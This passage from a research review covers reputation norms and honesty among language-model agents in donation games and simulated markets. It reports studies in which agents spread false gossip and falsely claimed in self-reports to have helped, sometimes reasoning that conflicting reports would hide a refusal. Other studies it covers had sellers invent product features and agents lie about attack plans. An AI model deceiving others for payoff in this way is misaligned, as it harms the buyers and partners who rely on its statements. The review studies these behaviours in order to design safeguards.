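The last of these, asking the model to maximise cooperation, moved the norms towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of help to bad people, for example, rose from 62 to 87 percent, and its approval of refusals fell from 70 to 44 percent. In the server market, that would turn a gain of 1.21 from sanctioning a bad partner into a loss of 0.15. So with public records, asking this model to maximise cooperation would lead to a norm that produces less of it. The model seems to have associated the goal with approving of helpful acts, and not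 with what happens to liars when nobody sanctions them.

Other instructions had less predictable effects. Asking Phi-4 to imagine itself as the donor raised its approval of refusals to help bad people from 53 to 84 percent, which brought it close to simple standing. The same instruction made Llama 3.1 8B judge all donors more harshly. Llama 3.1 8B called almost every donor bad when asked to imagine everyone judging as it did, including 98 percent of those who had helped a good person. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed under any instruction.

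### Newer models and larger groups

Developers have since replaced all 21 models. The best available evidence on newer models, a study of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, doesn't support the idea that current models excuse punishers more readily. We might have expected them to, because the larger or later model in most families was closer to simple standing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also no longer their developers' latest models.

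Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, first worked out which norms sustain cooperation in groups. In their game, three players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of R, and all three share it equally, whether or not they contributed. For example, three agents might each test a server from the same batch and decide whether to add their findings to a shared report. With R = 2, each earns a net 1 if all contribute. If one keeps its findings to itself, it earns 1.33 and the other two earn 0.33 each.

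Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of a norm and an action rule. When R was 2 and each kind of error had a 2 percent rate, 656 combinations were stable and cooperative. When R was only 1.1, 128 remained, the same ones that had produced the most cooperation when R was 2. These 128 share a principle that the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". If both other players have good records, contributing is good and withholding is bad. If exactly one has a bad record, a good player withholds and keeps its good record.

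This fixes five of the twelve verdicts in the norm and leaves seven open, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible norms. The leading eight have the same structure. The researchers found the same principle in groups of four.

The case with one bad player matters because cheats are rare when they first appear, so a cheat usually meets two good players. Each of those players sees one good partner and one bad one. If they keep contributing, the cheat earns 1.33 every time and others copy it. Groups with two bad players are so rare in a cooperative population that the verdicts on them hardly affect anyone's earnings.

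Under the rule, punishing a liar by withholding from the group also hurts its honest members. In the example, if two good agents stop sharing their findings because the third is a known liar, the liar loses 1.33 and each good agent loses 0.33. Expelling the liar would avoid this, but the model doesn't include that option.

Under 12 of the 128 combinations, a population can also get stuck with almost everyone having a bad record. If too few agents start with good records, those with bad records rarely meet two good partners and so can't recover, and eventually almost no good records are left. Wei and colleagues found that this happens only if observers wrongly assign bad records far more often than good ones. A language model that judged harshly whenever it was unsure could err in this way.

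Between September and December 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge all twelve cases, 50 times each. The basic prompt gave the payoffs, the players' records and the act, with the labels X and Y in place of "cooperate" and "defect". In a second prompt, they added the features that the leading eight norms share, including that a good player may withhold help from a bad one. In a third, they explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding help can be a legitimate sanction.

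With the basic prompt, both models judged much like image scorers, approving of contributions and disapproving of withholding whatever the others' records were. With either of the fuller prompts, they approved less of helping bad players and more of withholding from them. The change was largest when both of the other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models excused withholding in a minority of cases. They apparently extended the two-player rule to groups where everyone else is bad, and so missed the case on which stability depends, because their judgments would let the first cheat in a group keep its profit.

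The wording may partly explain the basic result. The labels were neutral, but the prompt described X as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for a shared outcome, which makes it sound admirable. The prompt also asked whether the act was acceptable, whereas Pires and colleagues asked for an opinion of the person. Withholding in a group also hurts bystanders, which could be a good reason to disapprove when one of the others is honest, though not when both are bad. So this study can't establish whether GPT-5 would judge a two-player refusal more harshly than GPT-4o did.

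Across the two studies, telling models to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring, while explaining that withholding help can be a justified sanction moved them away from it. This suggests how to instruct a judge, but the models and games differed, so the comparison is tentative and needs further testing.

### Judging those who expose cheats

Neither study included a lie or a comparison group of people answering the same questions. Literature searches in October 2026 found no study in which language models judge an agent that lied to a known liar, although one may exist. A few related experiments cover parts of the question.

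*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how five models and 867 people judged whistleblowing. In the scenario, a physician's colleague billed an insurer for services he never provided, and the physician either kept quiet or reported him to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Reporting raised ratings of the physician's character by 1.23 points on a six-point scale among the 125 people in the main comparison. It also raised the models' ratings, by 0.62 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by more than 2 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b.

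So these models give credit for exposing a cheat, at least when the report is true, which the earlier table of sanctions calls a truthful warning. The result also fits Odouard and Price's rule that an agent should lose reputation for failing to report, because the physician who kept quiet got the lower rating.

People thought the physician who reported was more likely to want to harm his colleague than the one who kept quiet, whereas the models' ratings of hostility differed little or inconsistently between the two. Four of the five models also connected hostile motives with bad character less strongly than people did. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in four much newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four rated the reporting physician as more concerned for others and less hostile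 than people did.

A judge that overlooks motives does little harm if it can check whether a report is true, but otherwise the reporter's motive is evidence of whether to believe it. Peters and Fonseca's gossipers often lied to competitors, and a judge that assumed every accuser had good intentions would believe too many false reports.

Wu and Shi also tested what leads a model to mention hostile motives. They gave Gemma 4 12B a story in which an insurance employee either exposes colleagues who misled customers or keeps quiet, and had it complete a sentence about his reasons. It named a hostile motive in at most 1 percent of completions, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers. When they added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model named one in 55 to 93 percent of completions. A marketplace should therefore tell its judge when an accuser competes with the accused,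 since the model probably won't suggest a hostile motive unprompted.

To check whether the model was hiding its suspicions, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. The probes also detected little hostility, so asking the model to be more candid would probably not help. This evidence comes from one model, and the internals of the Claude models weren't available for the same check.

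Models seem to expect more punishment than people do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, how observers would and should react to 450 breaches of social norms. For strangers, about 60 percent of human answers were to do nothing. The models predicted sanctions too often, mainly gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers should do, they chose gossip less and confrontation more.

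This doesn't contradict the image scoring that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed, because a model may endorse confronting a wrongdoer while disapproving of someone who withholds help from one. Rai and colleagues didn't ask how observers would judge the person who did the confronting, and that judgment determines whether a punisher loses reputation.

Other studies don't test how models judge an agent that deceives a known wrongdoer. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), for instance, models judge someone who praises a close friend's mediocre work, but the friend hasn't deceived anybody. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an experiment by Thilo Hagendorff in which GPT-4 chose in 98 percent of trials to mislead a burglar about where an expensive item was. The experiment didn't test how GPT-4 would rate another agent that did the same.

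### A test with known liars

The method of Pires and colleagues needs only modest changes to cover honesty. Instead of helping or not helping, the seller's agent would tell the buyer about the failing disk, treat the buyer in one of the six ways in the earlier table of sanctions, or falsely warn others about the buyer. With these eight actions, three possible records for the buyer (good, bad or unknown) and two for the seller (good or bad), there would be 48 cases. With 500 wordings of each case, a model would answer 24,000 prompts, about half as many as in the original study. If the wordings were independent, the margin of error on each percentage would be at most about 4 points.

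The seller's own record belongs in the design because it distinguishes the leading eight from one another. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a model lets two known liars restore their reputations by lying to each other. Varying how the buyer got its bad record would also help. Image scoring gives the same record to a buyer that cheated an honest agent and one that lied only to another liar, but a model might treat them differently.

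Each prompt should ask both whether the seller's agent deserves a good record and whether the next buyer should believe what it says. A model might excuse a lie told to a liar and still advise others not to trust the agent that told it. A single verdict would hide that difference, which matters to anyone who later relies on the seller's statement. People should answer a sample of the same prompts so that researchers can tell whether a judgment is peculiar to the models or common among humans.

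The results would go into the earlier formula, where the difference between a model's approval of each sanction and its approval of honest dealing shows whether the punisher ends up better off. The most informative comparison is between lying to a known liar and refusing to sell to one. If a model approves of the refusal and condemns the lie, a marketplace could let it judge sellers without excusing any false statement. If it condemns both, the marketplace would have to add the excuse for refusing to the model's instructions and rerun the same prompts to check that the model applies it.

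## Reputation and lying in populations of language-model agents

Researchers have used language models as players as well as judges, putting groups of them into donation games, markets and contests over shared resources and varying what the agents could find out about one another. Most of these experiments measure whether agents help each other, and only a few measure whether they tell the truth. Changing the agents' prompts can alter their behaviour as much as a reputation system does.

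### Gossip in the donation game

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a framework called ALIGN, in which agents had no shared ratings and relied on public gossip. Nine agents running on the same model played a donation game in which helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and it then wrote a message to everyone in one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism). Later donors could read all the earlier messages. Each pair met once over 36 rounds, so each agent was the donor four times and nobody could return a favour directly.

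Zhu and colleagues first worked out when self-interested agents could cooperate in this game. Let γ, the discount factor, be the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor that helps loses c now, gains b in its next game, loses c again in the one after, and so on. This stream is worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) in total. A donor that refuses gets 0, provided that nobody helps it afterwards. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium when

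γ ≥ c/b

The threshold is 0.2 with the experiment's payoffs and one third with the server's. In a marketplace, γ can also stand for the chance that an agent will still be there for another deal.

If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation is never an equilibrium, even when all agents see every act. A donor in the last round gains nothing by helping, so it refuses. The donor in the round before then has no reason to protect its reputation, so it refuses too, and so on back to the first round. Cooperation also fails in an endless game if only the two partners know what the donor did. Even when gossip makes cooperation possible, universal refusal is also an equilibrium.

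Zhu and colleagues' proof for gossip covers a donor facing a partner with a clean record, but not a donor facing a known defector. In the strategy they use, donors help anyone whom no message has accused of refusing, and recipients truthfully report what donors did. If a donor refuses a known defector, the defector truthfully reports the refusal and the donor loses all future help, so the donor would do better to help. Image scoring has the same flaw. Recipients could remove this incentive to help defectors by reporting only unjustified refusals, as under simple standing, but then the defector would have to refrain from reporting the agent that had just punished it.

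### What eight models did

Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times per condition with each of eight models, four of which they class as chat models and four as reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the donor chose to help.

| Model | No messages | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
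| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (chat) | 0 | 94 | 54 | 81 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8 | 60 | 0 | 47 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0 | 98 | 2 | 99 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 (reasoning) | 0 | 73 | 0 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 19 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models. Every game had 36 rounds, so the second and third columns of figures differ only in what the agents believed about when the game would end. The reasoning models almost stopped helping when they knew which round was last, as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini kept helping. GPT-4o mini also helped every time at γ = 0.1, which is below the threshold, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode almost never did. At γ = 0.5, o4-mini helped in 97 percent of cases and DeepSeek's reasoning mode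 in 80 percent. Reputation therefore explains fairly well how the strongest reasoning models behave, but GPT-4o mini seems to help by default, even though it was told to maximise its own payoff.

In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0. When nobody had told the agents what the numbers meant, cooperation mostly collapsed, falling from 98 to 20 percent for o4-mini. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval, four models did worse than with full messages and the other four did about as well or slightly better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't replace open-ended gossip. Their evidence is weak, because with five runs per condition, each of the four drops is no larger than about its standard error. The experiment shows more clearly that agents need to agree on what a report means, and a marketplace can define that in one sentence of its rules.

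Some of the results also depend on the prompts. In the main runs, agents received an explanation of how to find an equilibrium and wrote reflections that they could reread later. Without the explanation, cooperation fell from 94 to 58 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and from 73 to 46 percent for Kimi K2, but rose from 60 to 91 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Without the reflections, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 never helped at all. Removing either one hardly changed the results for o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode.

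Zhu and colleagues also tried a market with six sellers and six buyers, whose payoffs happen to match those of the server sale. A seller that delivers low quality to a buyer who chose the expensive customised product gains 1, and the buyer loses 3. With reviews, sellers running on DeepSeek's reasoning mode delivered high quality 99 percent of the time, up from 11 percent without them. For GPT-4o mini the share rose only from 0 to 13 percent, and average earnings didn't improve. The sellers never described their products, so the experiment doesn't test whether reviews deter false claims.

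Two earlier studies gave language-model agents reputations. In one, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), successive generations of agents played a donation game in which they could see one another's recent behaviour. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned clearly more than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than those on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues point out that this game had a known end, so cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. A correct calculation of self-interest therefore can't explain why the agents kept cooperating. Results also varied between runs with the same model.

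In RepuNet, the system in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), agents formed opinions of each other from their own dealings and gossip, then decided whom to stay connected to. Cooperative agents formed clusters and isolated exploitative ones. But Zhu and colleagues note that some of RepuNet's agents were altruists from the start, which makes its cooperation weaker evidence about self-interested agents. RepuNet's agents were also more willing to pass on good news than bad, which protects cheats. ALIGN had a milder form of this problem. In a version of the game where both sides act at once, only about 40 percent of the messages about a defection were negative in tone.

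### Lies in the gossip

Some of ALIGN's agents spread false gossip without being told to. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help. In another, Qwen3 accused a donor of defecting when it had helped, and urged everyone to refuse to help that donor in future. Neither had anything obvious to gain, so these may be mistakes, but a false accusation does the same damage to an honest agent whether it is mistaken or malicious.

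Zhu and colleagues then added hostile agents. One always refused to help and never sent messages. The other agents helped it less as reports about it accumulated. Because it was silent, nobody reported those who refused to help it, so refusing carried no risk. The test therefore can't show whether these agents would excuse a justified refusal.

In a harder test, two attackers never helped, praised each other and spread false accusations about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking gossip against their own experience. Since no pair meets twice, an agent has no direct experience of its next partner, but it can still identify liars. If it helped an attacker and then reads a report that it refused, it knows the report is false. The attackers were also a small minority, and a company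 running many agents could field far more of them.

In the clearest test of honesty, donors could publish a report about their own conduct alongside the recipient's report. DeepSeek's reasoning mode still helped in 100 percent of cases and o4-mini in 94 percent, and their reports were true 100 and 97 percent of the time. But cooperation fell from 94 to 15 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 percent for Kimi K2, and from 69 to 0 percent for Qwen3. Only 15, 49 and 36 percent of their reports about themselves, respectively, were true. Llama 4 Maverick's figures suggest that it nearly always claimed to have helped, whether or not it had.

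Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models when donors can lie about themselves. This is fair for five of the eight models, but in the other three, the chance to lie removed most or all of the cooperation that gossip had produced. One of Qwen3's explanations shows why. It predicted that the recipient would report the refusal truthfully but that later donors wouldn't know which of the two conflicting reports to believe, so it could refuse and claim to have helped. A marketplace could prevent this by ignoring sellers' reports about their own conduct.

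### Agents that learn from payoffs

All these agents get their behaviour from training on text and from their prompts. *The Reciprocity Gradient* instead trains a neural network only on its own payoffs. The network plays a donation game against opponents with fixed rules, choosing how much to give and what to report about others. It models the other players from their public behaviour, then traces how a small change in its own donation or report would alter reputations, how those reputations would alter other players' later choices, and how those choices would affect its payoff.

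Against opponents that used stern judging and reported honestly, the network learned to treat partners according to their reputation. It earned 93 to 95 percent of the benchmark payoff in populations of 5 to 30 agents. Standard learning methods learned to treat everyone the same way. In many other populations, doing so is the best reply, and every method found it. As in the server example, simple standing gives a learner less reason to discriminate than stern judging does.

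The paper uses simple standing as the judging rule in a test of reporting. One of the learning network's partners, a cooperator, helped generously while its own reputation was high and stopped when it got too little praise. Another never helped. The network learned to vary its reports because praising the cooperator kept the help coming. The profitable reports were also accurate in this case, but the network learned to make them only because they were profitable.

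A further test combined the two tasks, using specially designed opponents. The network reached about 99 percent of the payoff from full cooperation when the same partners could meet again. When each pair met only once, so that only reputation linked the agents, the payoff fell to 79 percent. The network still treated partners differently, but its reports became the same for everyone. It gained nothing from accurate reporting and so had no incentive to learn it, as in the simulations by Számadó and colleagues.

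This research tests what a single newcomer would learn in an established population, not whether a norm would survive if every agent were learning. Cooperation may be harder to achieve in that case. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites 2021 work by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues, in which agents learned a donation game by trial and error with public reputation labels. Cooperation didn't arise until the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra internal reward.

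### Sellers that invent features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a market closer to the server sale, in which agents write product listings and can lie in them. The products came from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each seller saw some of a product's true features and the rival sellers' listings, then wrote its own. Yang and colleagues counted an added feature as a fabrication if the full catalogue entry didn't support it. The sellers ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all well behind current models.

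Under competition, between 63 and 80 percent of the claims sellers added were false, even when they were instructed to list only genuine features. Yang and colleagues describe this as lying in a majority of listings, but their fabrication rate is a share of added claims, not of listings. A seller that added one false feature and nothing else would therefore score 100 percent.

The prompts explain part of this figure. Yang and colleagues created competition by telling sellers that their only objective was to beat their rivals, or that they would lose the sale if they left out any feature a rival listed. The second version ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take as permission to ignore the honesty instruction. The sellers had conflicting instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would lie if their instructions mentioned only honesty and profit.

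Yang and colleagues also tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict ban and an appeal to ethics. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a lower reputation made a large difference, and only for two models. Among sellers told to win at all costs, the warning cut the fabrication rate to 48 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rates for Gemma and Llama stayed at 81 and 72 percent. Buyer agents running on the same four models chose a listing with invented features over the honest version of the same product at least 80 percent of the time.

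### A penalty based on complaints

A platform usually can't check whether a product is really waterproof, so Yang and colleagues designed a penalty, CARP, that relies on complaints. The complaint rate D is

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + noise

where H is the share of buyers a seller misled, p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p_false is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. Suppose a seller misleads 20 percent of its buyers, half of them complain, and so do 5 percent of the others. Then D is 14 percent.

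Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of up to five stars. A low rating reduces its sales, and the rating slowly recovers if no penalties follow. In each round the platform lowers r by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here c is the strength of the penalty, not the cost of honesty. The threshold τ, which Yang and colleagues set at about 7.5 percent, forgives the complaints that even an honest seller would get. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and complain less often. With their λ of about 3.6, a complaint above the threshold lowers a five-star seller's rating 4.6 times as much as that of a seller with no stars. If c is 1, the seller in the example loses about 1.5 stars from a rating of five, or about 0.9 from a rating of 2.5, before any recovery.

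This is a first-order norm run by a platform. The penalty depends on the seller's conduct and rating, not on the buyer's record. A seller that deceived a known liar about a disk would receive the same penalty as one that deceived an honest buyer, if both buyers complained. The norm avoids the weakness of image scoring, in which agents lose reputation by punishing others, because the platform lowers the seller's rating and sales then fall automatically. The harsher penalty for trusted sellers also addresses the problem that a high image score lets an agent lie with impunity.

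Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a flat penalty and 89 percent under a version of CARP without the forgiveness threshold. A perfectly calculating seller could keep its lies just below the threshold, but Yang and colleagues estimate that this would mislead only 2.3 percent of buyers in their basic setting, and 12.5 percent if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When they told models to try this, the models misjudged the threshold and lost their ratings.

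The rule depends on honest complaints, though. The simulation generates complaints from a formula, so rivals never file false ones. A competitor that could push an honest seller's complaint rate above the threshold would do the most damage when the seller's rating was highest.

### Did the penalty make sellers honest?

Yang and colleagues tested whether sellers would stop lying out of self-interest, and not just because they had been told to. They compared sellers whose reputation stayed high even if they lied with sellers whose reputation could fall. The researchers' code also sent some sellers a short note only after their reputation fell, and sent others a neutral note of similar length at the same points.

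| Arm | Can lying lower reputation? | Note to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | none |
| B | no | neutral |
| C | yes | neutral |
| D | yes | about the fall in reputation and sales |

The neutral note and the penalty made almost no difference. Sellers in arm C lied about as much as those in arm B, although lying now lost them sales. Only sellers in arm D changed their behavior. When the note stayed in their context after the first fall in their ratings, fabrication dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When the note appeared only in rounds after a fall, sellers went back to lying as soon as their ratings recovered.

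Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest. The note never mentions honesty, and sellers' stated reasons in arm D mostly linked a fall in their rating to a claim they had added. However, the note said that whatever sellers had changed was hurting them and that they should "Reverse that specific change this round". A model that simply obeyed would remove its invented features. No arm gave sellers this note without a real fall in reputation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing reputation from the effect of the instruction.

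The result for arm C is the most informative about reputation by itself. Over six rounds, the language models didn't work out that their false claims were causing their sales to fall. In the evolutionary models this wouldn't matter, because liars that earn less become rarer whether or not they understand why. In a real market, developers would have to notice the low ratings and change or replace their agents. Until then, the penalty would protect buyers mainly by steering them away from liars.

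### Permission to lie

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that lie about their plans. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini managed industry and armies for up to 40 turns. Each could see the resources of about five neighbours and attack one of them per turn. All the agents drew on a shared environment, and its collapse would end the game for everyone. The researchers deliberately and falsely told the agents that green industry could restore this environment.

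Before each turn, agents announced whom they would attack, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else. They varied whether the prompt told agents they were allowed to lie, and whether agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been. The table shows the share of agents that survived to the end and, in brackets, how much of the environment was left.

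| | No record of truthfulness | Record of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of lying | 26% (40%) | 32% (54%) |
| Permission to lie | 40% (46%) | 47% (61%) |

Both changes improved survival and preserved more of the environment. Permission to lie could do this because announcements in this game are usually threats, and a false threat can be better for the neighbour than a true one. In the most common lies, an agent announced an attack and then attacked someone else or no one. Promising peace and then attacking made up at most about 2 percent of announcements. We can therefore infer little from the survival figures about a market, where a lie about a disk directly harms the buyer who believes it. Survival was also higher, at 65 percent, when agents made no announcements, although the environment collapsed more often.

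Agents lied in 44 percent of announcements when the prompt didn't mention lying and in 65 percent when one added passage permitted it. The record of truthfulness left the overall lie rate largely unchanged and reduced only the rare broken promises of peace. Some of the announcements counted as lies may have been changes of mind, since agents received new information between the announcement and the attack.

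A likely reason for the weak effect is that nothing in the game made a liar's next deal worse, even though the record showed who had lied. Agents attacked about as often with the record as without it. Bhandary and colleagues wrote the paper at a five-day workshop and used a single model, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other agents.

### Agents that can punish

In other experiments, agents can punish, but only for failing to help. Vallinder and Hughes let agents in their donation game give up some of their own resources to reduce another's. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more when they had this option, while those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o didn't. This fits the theory's finding that costly punishment is beneficial only under narrow conditions, though here the payoff rules were the same for all three models and only the agents' use of punishment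 differed.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a public goods game in which agents could choose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward and punish each other at their own expense. Some models established and sustained cooperation, some wavered, some cooperated less and less, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated poorly, while several ordinary chat models cooperated well.

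Zhu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models sometimes act selfishly because they respond more closely to incentives. Their reasoning models refused to help when nothing rewarded it and mostly helped when gossip did. If reasoning by itself made agents selfish, better models would be harder to govern through reputation. Zhu and colleagues' results are compatible with the free-riding in the public goods game if the sanctions there were too weak or too rarely used to make free-riding unprofitable, since punishing is itself a sacrifice that a self-interested agent would rather leave to others.

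That problem is smaller when agents adapt to how others react to them. Bhandary and colleagues describe 2026 work by Gupta and colleagues in which agents shared a common resource, learned from one another and could punish. The agents developed cooperative norms without explicit knowledge of the payoffs. Punishing a liar would be harder than punishing someone who takes too much, because the other agents must first find out that the statement was false.
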